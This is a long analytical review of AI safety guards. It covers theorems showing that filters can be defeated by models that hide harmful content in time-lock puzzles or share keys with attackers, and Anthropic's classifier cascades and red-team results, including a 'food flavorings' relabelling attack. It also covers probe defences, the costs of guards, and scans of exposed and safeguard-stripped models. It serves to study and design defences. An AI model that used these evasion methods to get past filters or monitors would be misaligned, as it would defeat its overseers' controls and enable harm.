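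The difference arises because locking an answer takes much less computation than unlocking it. A weak model can therefore write a locked answer that a stronger filter can't unlock in time, and the harm occurs later, when someone unlocks it. The relevant comparison is between the filter and whoever receives the answer. The published version accordingly concludes that output filters fail if they are computationally weaker than the environment in which people use the answers.

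The theorem about filtering answers is further from practice than the one about filtering prompts, because its proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model. In the formal version, solving the puzzle that hides an answer's harm can take exponential time, which no real user has. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle could be easier, but the theorem would then cover only weaker filters. Many harmful answers also contain no puzzle, so a filter can read plain instructions for making a weapon immediately, just as a user can.

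The researchers accept that filtering is simple when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. A filter might well miss this because it would have to foresee how the plan would affect people. But the theorem doesn't show that real consequences are hard to foresee in the way that time-lock puzzles are hard to open.

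Two further theorems about prompts cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. The table compares all four theorems.

| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | What the altered model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Opens disguised requests from any user |
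| Prompts | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption | Has a public key that attackers can use |
| Answers | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Hides harmful content in its answers |

*LLM Censorship* (2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about filtering answers, using different arguments. It showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program does something forbidden, and that a reversible encoding can hide an answer's meaning from a filter. The encoding argument requires the model and the user to share a secret, as Ball and colleagues point out, whereas anyone willing to do the computation can open a time-lock puzzle.

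### Which models and which users

The theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the results should "always hold for any filter-based alignment system". Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the altered model is a new construction wrapped around the original, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues themselves call the altered model's behaviour contrived.

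One of their two replies is that a filter imposed from outside, by someone who can't inspect the model, has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters alone, but it is weaker for a deployer who needs a filter only for the one open-weight model they have chosen.

They also reply that flaws which looked artificial to cryptographers have later caused real damage. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack on a language model is. The theorem doesn't explain why guards failed on Base64 in *TRACE*, because software can decode Base64 almost instantly.

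The theorem also concerns only deliberate attackers. Harmless prompts almost never trigger the altered model's harmful behaviour, so the result doesn't limit how well a filter handles ordinary users or crude attacks. The theorem requires harmless prompts to be varied enough to hide something in, so it doesn't apply to a service where users choose from a short menu.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in existing models. As they gave filters more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. Their filters were mostly keyword-based, and they also identified harm by keywords, so this is weak evidence about guards that are language models.

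### Whether intelligence can be separated from judgement

Ball and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2025 that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They applied this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check what other AI systems do. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

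This reply treats ability as a single quantity. A filter might recognise harm as well as the model does and still be much worse at writing software or diagnosing illness, in which case the deployer has good reason to use both. The theorem is also about computing time, which is different from intelligence. A fast filter fails because it can't decode the hidden content in time, however well it could judge that content. The result therefore supports a narrower claim, that a filter sometimes needs about as much computation as the model it protects, but doesn't show that the two must be the same system. The published version drops the claim about intelligence and judgement from its title and abstract, though it still says that external filters cannot achieve safety.

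A weak checker can also use an interactive proof, in which it questions a powerful but untrusted system until it is either convinced or rejects the claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed such proofs for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement. One of their examples is a legal contract too long and expensive for a person to check in full. If the final result would stay the same even with a small share of the human judgements wrong, the checker can check a sample of them. In one version, the number of judgements it needs depends on that share, not on the length of the contract.

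This shows that weakness alone doesn't prevent useful oversight, but someone has to define the computation exactly and the model has to produce a proof, which is far more than a deployer can expect from an ordinary chatbot. Chen and colleagues also cite a result that no such method works for every computation that uses an outside source.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs tasks for which a defence that computes more after it sees the input is provably stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model in advance. The tasks are artificial and the proof needs several cryptographic assumptions, but the result gives some theoretical support for letting a guard reason longer about a suspicious prompt.

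### When the protected model is small

The main prompt-filter theorem sets a floor that depends on the strength of the protected model. It is most relevant to a provider that uses a small, fast guard to screen prompts to a very large model. A deployer who protects an 8B model with an 8B guard has no size gap, and even a 4B guard does roughly half as much computation per token as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model.

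A small model also limits how well an attacker can hide a request. If unlocking the request takes more computation than the model can perform, the model can't answer it. Some of the weakest models in the attack tests similarly couldn't follow complicated jailbreaks.

But a guard the same size as the model it protects may still do less computation. Suppose an 8B model reasons for 5,000 tokens before it answers, while its 8B guard reads the prompt and outputs one word. The model then takes thousands of times as many sequential steps as the guard. Running code or sending the request to a larger model would also give the protected model more computation than the guard. The deployer could narrow the gap by limiting the model's reasoning or by letting the guard reason too. A probe avoids much of the problem because it uses the protected model's own computation.

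Making the guard as strong as the model doesn't help in the same way when the guard filters answers, because the relevant comparison is then between the guard and the person who receives them. Nor does it help if the model shares a key with an attacker, and someone who downloads weights from an unknown source may be unable to rule this out. Both cases require a model that someone has built to conceal harm. If a small model is honestly trained and answers in plain language, a guard of similar strength avoids the known theoretical barrier, though it may still have blind spots.

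### The difficulty of judging harm at all

A guard needs some minimum capability, however weak the model it protects. Llama 3.2 3B missed most rule violations by web agents, and it would miss the same violations whether the agent ran on a 3B model or a 70B one. Cryptographic theorems don't specify this minimum, which depends on the policy and on what the guard has learned.

For some policies, no guard can be perfect, however strong it is. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a model can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. An algorithm can check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide, for every program, whether it will ever take a harmful action. If the model's answers have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in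 principle, though there may be no general method for finding it.

A guard can be subject to this limit and still make very few errors in ordinary use. But a low average error rate doesn't protect against someone who searches for the inputs it gets wrong. Amer and colleagues calculate that if one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, at least one use in 2,000 ends in harm, however well the guard does on everyone else.

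In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a related proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends constant testing and updates to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

Some rules take almost no judgement to enforce. Amer and colleagues show that software can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it sees every action beforehand and can stop it. For example, a program that adds up prices and controls payments can enforce the shopping agent's $200 limit without a language model.

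## Measurements of what guarding costs, and who bears it

A guard as large as the model it protects avoids the known theoretical barrier to filtering prompts, but it can double the computation per request. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a model with *N* parameters does roughly 2*N* arithmetic operations per token, excluding a part that grows with the length of the text. If the guard and the protected model process the same number of tokens, the guard increases compute by a fraction equal to its size divided by the model's.

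| Guard | Memory at four bits per parameter | Added compute, 8B model | Added compute, 400B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.3 GB | 7.5% | 0.15% |
| 4B | 2 GB | 50% | 1% |
| 8B | 4 GB | 100% | 2% |
| 20B | 10 GB | 250% | 5% |

Proportionally, the same 8B guard therefore adds 50 times as much to the bill of a deployer with an 8B model as to that of a provider with a 400B one. Memory can be the tighter limit. Two 8B models at four bits per parameter would fill an 8-gigabyte graphics card, leaving no room for the text they process.

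The table assumes dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends only on the parameters active for each token. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guard of this kind with only a few billion active parameters. The machine still needs enough memory to hold all the parameters.

A guard usually accounts for a smaller share of the delay than of the compute. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, but it writes an answer one token at a time, with another pass through all the parameters for each. A guard that outputs a single label needs almost none of these extra passes. *Persona Guardrail* aims for under 100 milliseconds on 90% of calls. It meets this target partly by turning away users whose prompts exceed a length limit, which happens with 2.1% of its traffic.

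A guard can also run while the protected model is writing. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested guards this way for models that work on encrypted text. Every guard finished before the model had written a 200-token answer, so the user waited no longer. But Llama Guard ran either on a second GPU or on the model's own, and sharing reduced the number of requests that GPU could handle at once from sixteen to eight. A deployer with only one GPU has to accept that reduction.

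Checks that write text lose this advantage. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay and energy use rise with the number of output tokens. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs several altered copies of each prompt through the model, raised both by more than 400% for Llama 3.1 8B. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which guards that reason before they answer had 170.7% more delay than a guard that gives only a label, or 34.9% more when the reasoning was limited to one sentence. Sreedhar and colleagues found that limiting the reasoning this way lost most of its benefit on policies that contradict a guard's training, so a deployer with unusual rules may have to accept the longer wait. A full loop of answer, critique and revision also adds delay and energy use, because the model writes three texts for each one the user sees.

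### How Anthropic cut its overhead

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes two guards that screen Anthropic's models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one reading prompts and the other reading answers as the model writes them. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the guards and 14% without them. The guards added 23.7% to the compute and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

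The best-known result of that paper comes from an earlier prototype, which refused many more harmless requests than the version with 23.7% overhead. Anthropic offered 405 people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, and nobody found one in over 3,000 hours. The paper doesn't show that the later version would have resisted these attacks equally well.

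Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. An attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guards with one that checks the answer together with the prompt. Attackers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt, but the new guard needed 50% more compute than the old pair.

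To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade. Let *c*₁ be the cost of running the first classifier on one conversation, *c*₂ the cost of running the second, and *f* the share of conversations that the first passes on. The average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* *c*₂.

The first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives total compute of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report. Sending even less traffic to the second classifier could therefore save little more, so the first had to use less compute.

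The final system, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses a probe as the first stage. A probe on all the layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4B guard would need about 8 billion. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's figure. This also matches the reported saving.

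Training a probe to judge an answer while the model is still writing it is awkward, because each training label applies to a whole conversation. A harmful answer may open with a harmless sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards flagging that sentence. The researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at each position *t* by

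*w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>/τ),

where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A low score on a harmless opening then costs the probe almost nothing, while one confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot. When the second classifier reads a conversation, the system combines its score with the probe's in nearly equal parts. The combination worked better than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

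Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares this system with the single guard that read everything, which used the most compute of the team's designs. The reduction from the previous generation was about 29-fold. Some of the reduction came from newer models and better software, since updating the second classifier alone cut its compute to a third. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model.

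In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate in 2025. However, the paper's comparison of its four systems lists 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop about a third. It lists 0.036% for the cascade without a probe, so the system that uses the least compute refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced. Such low rates are also easier to reach for a narrow subject like weapons than for a general list of harms.

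In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. The earlier cascade had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, equivalent to about 1.7 in 198,000. That difference could easily be due to chance, so these tests don't establish that the final system, which uses less compute, is also more robust.

### OpenAI's 16%

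OpenAI confirms the widely repeated figure that reasoning about safety took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That equals about 19% on top of all other compute, which is how Anthropic measures its overhead. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. It also uses small classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model reviews, and sometimes runs the review in the background so that users don't wait. The 16% is therefore a peak rather than a typical share, and it is an even poorer guide to the compute needed to run a reasoning guard on every message.

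### What a small deployer can copy

Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy the design. Anthropic's researchers even set their thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. If a deployer with an 8B model and an 8B guard could send only 5.5% of traffic to the guard, the added compute would fall from 100% to about 5.5%. Memory use would not fall unless the machine loaded the guard only when needed, which would make the user wait.

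The method for creating training data is also partly public. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies it to downloadable guards with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its developers wrote a constitution with 2,940 subcategories and paired each harmful one with legitimate requests on the same topic that use similar words, so that the guard would learn to judge intent. They report an average F1 of 90.9% for the smaller version. Both guards read only prompts, so they lack the main improvement in Anthropic's newer system.

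A probe built on a small model may also be weaker. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with separate guards of several sizes. The best probes did about as well as a guard 2% of the size of the protected model. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, that guard would have several billion. If the same ratio held for an 8B model, the probe would do about as well as a guard with only 160 million parameters.

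The study found that retraining only a copy of the protected model's last layer to classify prompts produces a stronger classifier that still needs little compute. It did about as well as a guard model a quarter of the protected model's size, which would be 2 billion parameters for an 8B model. The researchers put the extra compute at 4.25%, but this figure is only illustrative because the real architecture is confidential. No one had attacked these classifiers directly, and the researchers warn that a cascade gives attackers a new target, because a prompt that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second stage.

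The attack testing is much harder to copy. A small deployer can't recruit hundreds of people to attack its system or measure a flag rate of 0.05% on a few hundred messages a day. Anthropic also labelled the probe's training data with a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than most small deployers could run.

### Reading harm from a small model's activations

Several studies have tried activation-based defences on small models directly. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, tested one on three 7B models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Their method takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read everything but before it writes anything. A classifier then compares them with stored examples of harmless prompts and attacks, using the similarity measure

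*K*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−γ‖*u* − *v*‖²),

which is close to 1 for nearly identical activations *u* and *v* and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. This lets the classifier draw a curved boundary between the two groups, where a simple probe can draw only a flat one. If the prompt falls on the wrong side, the system refuses. Otherwise the model continues from the computation it has already done, so the check adds no tokens.

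On Llama 2, the defence cut the success rate to zero for eight of nine kinds of jailbreak and to 0.74% for the ninth. It took 0.43 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 for a safety reminder, 8.24 for self-evaluation and 38.07 for SmoothLLM. Part of that speed probably comes from refusing attacks, since the system then doesn't have to write an answer.

The near-perfect scores also need some caution. The researchers' collection of activations included examples of all nine kinds of jailbreak, so the test mostly shows that the defence recognises familiar attack methods applied to new requests. Attack success also doesn't measure false alarms. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions from public datasets, which look very different from a jailbreak and are much easier to recognise as harmless than an honest question about a dangerous subject.

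Other work confirms that models of about this size usually represent harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in all 12 models it tested, including some whose refusals had been removed. One hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to find the direction, and reading it added about 4 milliseconds. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with 12.6 million parameters on Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 99% on one benchmark and 83–84% on two others.

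*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful in an independent set. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. However, a probe trained on a base model stayed about as accurate on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it, so deployers may not have to pay for a new probe for each new version of a model.

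Language matters for probes as it does for separate guards. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts and applied them to other languages in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones, the separation between them weakened in languages with less training text. A clinic that serves patients in such a language would need more of its own examples, and the model may not represent the difference clearly enough for a probe to learn from them.

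The evidence is less certain for models below about 1 billion parameters. Pal's analysis found that refusals and compliant replies almost merged inside Qwen2.5 0.5B, which suggests a problem but doesn't directly test whether the model represents harm. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) treats probe error as a function of the monitored model's size and the number of labels. Its formulas, fitted on the smaller models of a family, estimate whether adding labels or using a larger model is the cheaper way to reach a given error rate. A deployer who can't run a larger model can only add labels.

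### Guards that run on an ordinary processor

A deployer with no spare graphics processor (GPU) can use a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The simplest kind counts words and short strings of characters, gives rare ones more weight, and learns which counts go with attacks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared five such classifiers with guards that need a GPU.

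On attacks from the same sources as the training data, LightGBM, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, reached an F1 of 96.8%, and a fine-tuned 2B guard model reached 97.4%. The researchers put the guard model's cost at $13.54 per million requests, about five times LightGBM's $2.77. A simpler word-counting classifier scored 96.4% at a cost of $0.17.

These costs are the hourly rent of a cloud machine multiplied by the time one request takes. LightGBM and the 2B guard took almost the same time, 49.4 and 48.5 milliseconds, so nearly all of the saving comes from the difference in rent. The CPU machine costs $0.202 an hour and the GPU machine $1.006. The method assumes that each machine is always busy and handles one request at a time. A GPU can handle many requests together, which would narrow the gap for a busy service. A small service would pay for idle hours. Over a month,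 the CPU machine would cost about $147 and the GPU machine about $734, however few requests arrived. A deployer that already has a GPU with room for the guard would pay no extra rent.

The processor classifiers failed to generalize to new sources. When the researchers trained them on four collections of prompts and tested them on five others, none had an F1 score above 43%. F1 is a poor guide here because 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 98.5%. But LightGBM caught only 26% of the attacks, which is poor recall whatever the mix of prompts.

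Majhi and colleagues tried to fix this with GuardChain, a three-stage cascade. Fixed text patterns catch the obvious attacks. LightGBM then scores each remaining prompt from 0 to 1. The system blocks prompts above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and sends the rest to Mamba-130M, a compact neural classifier that runs on a graphics processor. The cascade raised F1 on the new sources only from 43.5% to 57.3%, because LightGBM confidently passed 72% of the new attacks as harmless and they never reached the stronger classifier. LightGBM relies on word counts, so it can be confident that a dangerous request is harmless when the request uses words it associates with harmless text.

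In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the first stage can only clear a conversation or pass it on, and the researchers set its threshold so that it passed on the vast majority of known attacks. A deployer could set a word counter's threshold the same way, but would then have to send much more traffic to the second stage, which would cancel the saving. GuardChain's F1 on familiar attacks was 91.1%, lower than that of LightGBM alone, apparently because the fixed patterns made errors.

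Mamba-130M on its own caught 97.5% of the attacks from new sources, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. Its training data may also have included the supposedly new sources. Training the 2B guard on a mixture of all nine sources raised its F1 on the same test from 79.5% to 99.7%, so it makes a large difference whether the training data covers the test's sources.

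#### Learning from a larger guard

A small classifier can do better if it learns from a larger guard's judgements. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 public prompts. They compressed the guard to four bits per parameter so that it fitted on an 8-gigabyte graphics card, and the labelling took about eight hours. They then trained several small models on the labels and timed them on a six-core desktop processor. The last column gives the break-even share of harmful requests, as in the earlier tables.

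| Guard | Time per request | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66M) | 24 ms | 77.1% | 10.3% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 128 ms | 70.8% | 3.8% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | not timed | 73.6% | 4.8% | 6% |

The 0.5B student nearly matched its teacher. Its speed was measured on a compressed version that was slightly worse at naming the kind of harm, so the speed and accuracy figures are for slightly different versions of the model. At a fixed threshold, all three guards missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts in a benchmark where many prompts were written to evade detection. The work covers only English.

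Some public datasets have licences that forbid commercial use, but adding these datasets to the training data of one small test model changed its average score by only 0.5 points and increased its false alarms. A company can therefore train such a guard on permissively licensed data with little loss in performance.

Classifiers that start from a pretrained text encoder fall between word counters and full guards. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and passes this to a simple classifier. This takes about 38 milliseconds on an older, inexpensive graphics processor. The smallest guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and 8 milliseconds, though on one of the fastest processors available. Speed and memory are no longer the main obstacle for a deployer who needs only familiar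 categories in English.

### Costs that do not fall with traffic

Much of the work comes before the first request arrives. Someone has to write the policy, collect and label examples, choose a threshold and test the result. This work costs a clinic nearly as much as it costs a company with a billion users.

Suppose that this work takes $5,000 of staff time, an invented figure. That comes to 50 cents per million requests for a deployer that handles 10 billion requests, but $5,000 per million for one that handles only a million, about 370 times what Majhi and colleagues estimate for running the 2B guard. Any plausible figure would still show that a small deployer spends less on computing than on staff time.

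The amount of labelled data needed varies widely with the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* used 1.26 million records, and Anthropic's comparison of probes with separate guards used about 70,000 prompts, while a basic probe can work with 200 examples. A guard that reads a written policy replaces this initial labelling with more computation on each request. That suits a deployer with little traffic and rules that change often, provided the machine has enough memory to run the model.

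Guards need to be measured at specific thresholds, because one with a good overall score can still miss most harmful prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports an example, a deployed 9B classifier. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, the classifier scored the harmful one higher 94% of the time. Yet at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 30% of harmful ones.

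Confirming a low false alarm rate takes many harmless requests. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* harmless requests is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. A service with 100 requests a day would need a month to collect that many, and someone would have to read every flagged message to decide whether the alarm was false. If the deployer skips this step, the burden falls on users whose harmless requests the guard blocks.

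### Free and shared tools

Hosted moderation services remove most of these costs because another company trains and runs the classifier. OpenAI, for example, offers classifiers with predefined policies through its Moderation API. But the deployer has to send users' text to the provider, so a clinic that keeps patient records on its own server can't use these services.

The deployer also depends on a service that can change or disappear. Google's Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, will shut down after 31 December 2026, and its operators will not offer direct help with moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who built on it has to find a replacement, choose new thresholds and test again, so they face all at once the fixed costs that the free service had saved them.

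A downloaded guard avoids both problems, because the text stays on the deployer's machine and nobody else can switch the guard off. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and deploy it. The download is free, but the deployer has to pay for the hardware to run it. At four bits per parameter, the 20B version takes up about 10 gigabytes, more than twice as much as an 8B model that it might protect. A downloaded guard also doesn't update itself, so the deployer has to notice when new attacks get past it and look for a newer version.

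Some organisations are trying to share the fixed costs. In February 2025, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up a nonprofit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that ROOST has $27 million in funding and plans to build open-source moderation consoles, policy templates and evaluation datasets for platforms that can't afford commercial tools. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community where developers exchange experience with open safety models.

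This arrangement moves part of the cost to large companies, which can spread it over far more users, but it leaves small deployers dependent on those companies' continued interest. The arrangement also can't cover work that differs from one service to the next. A clinic that started from a shared policy template and test set would still have to find out how often the guard blocks its own patients' questions about overdoses.

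## Scans of deployed systems and effects across the ecosystem

Lightweight guards and shared tools help only if deployers use them. Internet scans are the best source on what people run outside the large providers' services, but they record models and settings without showing what protections deployers have added.

### What a scan of exposed machines found

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, a research group, and Censys, an internet-scanning company, spent 293 days looking for machines exposed this way. Their results, published in January 2026 in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, cover 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

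Models with 8–14 billion parameters were the most common, appearing on 26% of hosts. Models with 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion parameters were almost as common. Four-bit versions made up 72% of the observed formats, and 16-bit versions 19%. The figures don't give an exact share for small models, because a typical host had two or three models and the 8–14 billion band extends well above 10 billion. But they do show that many people run models of the sizes that did worst in the attack tests.

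Fewer hosts offer a lasting service than the total count suggests. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts (13%) accounted for 76% of all observations.

Over 48% of hosts reported that they could call tools. SentinelLABS considers exposed hosts with tools the most serious risk, because a model with tools can act as well as write. In Ollama, however, the tool-calling label means only that the model can write a tool request in the right format, which other software then has to carry out. The figure therefore doesn't show how many deployers had connected their models to files or other systems.

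At least 201 hosts, about 0.1%, used a standard system prompt that removes the model's safeguards. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could read only some of the prompts. A host also doesn't need such a prompt if someone has already removed the model's refusals.

### What the scan could not measure

The hosts are not a representative sample of small deployers. A clinic that keeps Ollama's default setting doesn't appear in the scan, and people who open their machines to the internet may be less careful than average in other ways. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public language-model services and describes insecure default settings as a common problem. It has the same bias because it also covers only publicly reachable services.

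SentinelLABS also didn't measure which deployers run a guard. A guard usually runs in the user-facing application, where a scan of Ollama can't detect it. Such a guard wouldn't protect an exposed host, because a stranger who connects to Ollama directly bypasses the application. Most of these hosts probably have only the model's own refusals as protection against strangers.

Surveys collect answers directly from deployers, but about broader problems. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used open models. Asked about their difficulties, 27% named computing costs and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. The second figure combines several concerns, so it doesn't show how many developers worry about harmful answers or how many run a guard. None of these sources gives the share that run a guard, which is the number most needed for judging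 how safe small deployments are.

### The argument about the whole ecosystem

Weakly guarded small models could undo some of the protection that large providers pay for. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people run small models.
2. Small models have weaker safeguards of their own.
3. Their deployers often leave out guards, because of the cost or for other reasons.
4. People who want to misuse a model move to the least guarded one that meets their needs.
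5. The safety of large providers' services therefore overstates the safety of AI overall.

#### How widely people run small models

Like the scan, download figures support the first premise. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B were among the ten most downloaded models released between August 2024 and August 2025. These were the two models most vulnerable to disguised requests in Pal's attack tests.

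But the numbers of downloads and hosts don't measure how much models are used. A large model on a provider's servers may answer more requests in an hour than thousands of home machines do in a month. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. DeepSeek, whose main models are far too large for a consumer graphics card, became the most requested developer that month. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users too narrow a group to represent everyone. Many people clearly run small models, but it is unclear how much of the total use those models account for.

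#### How weak the safeguards are

Small models fail more often on average in the attack tests, but training can matter more than size, as it does for Phi-3.5-mini. Some very large open-weight models are also weakly protected. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer.

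The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The second premise therefore applies to many open-weight models, whatever their size, which weakens the case for treating small models as the main gap in protection.

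#### Why deployers leave guards out

Cost is a weak explanation for leaving out a basic guard model for English, since a 0.5B-parameter classifier runs on an ordinary desktop processor. Cost is a better explanation when the deployer needs unusual rules, another language or checks on an agent's actions. Some deployers leave safeguards out because they don't want them.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that between January 2024 and March 2026, people uploaded to Hugging Face 3,471 models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of all entries. In late 2025, a tool called Heretic made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command, and the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

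Many people have legitimate reasons for running an unguarded model. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without any signal. A general harm filter would not help them and would occasionally block a harmless request. In their case, *h* in the earlier arithmetic is close to zero, so even a good guard does net harm. A writer or security researcher may also need text that a general guard would block. Counting every unguarded small model as a safety gap would therefore exaggerate the problem.

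#### Whether misuse moves

The fourth premise, displacement, can be put as a formula. Let *b* be the share of harmful attempts that a provider's guards block, *m* the share of blocked users who try another model, and *v* the chance that the other model gives them what they wanted. The share of harm that the guards really prevent is then

*b*(1 − *mv*).

Suppose that *b* is 95% and *m* is 50%, both invented figures. If the user wants abusive messages, almost any model can write them, so *v* is close to 1 and the guards prevent only about 48% of the harm. If the user wants expert help that a small model can give only 2% of the time, the guards prevent about 94%. The best objection to the displacement argument is that small models can do only limited harm. This objection is therefore strong for technical tasks but weak for insults, spam and simple scams.

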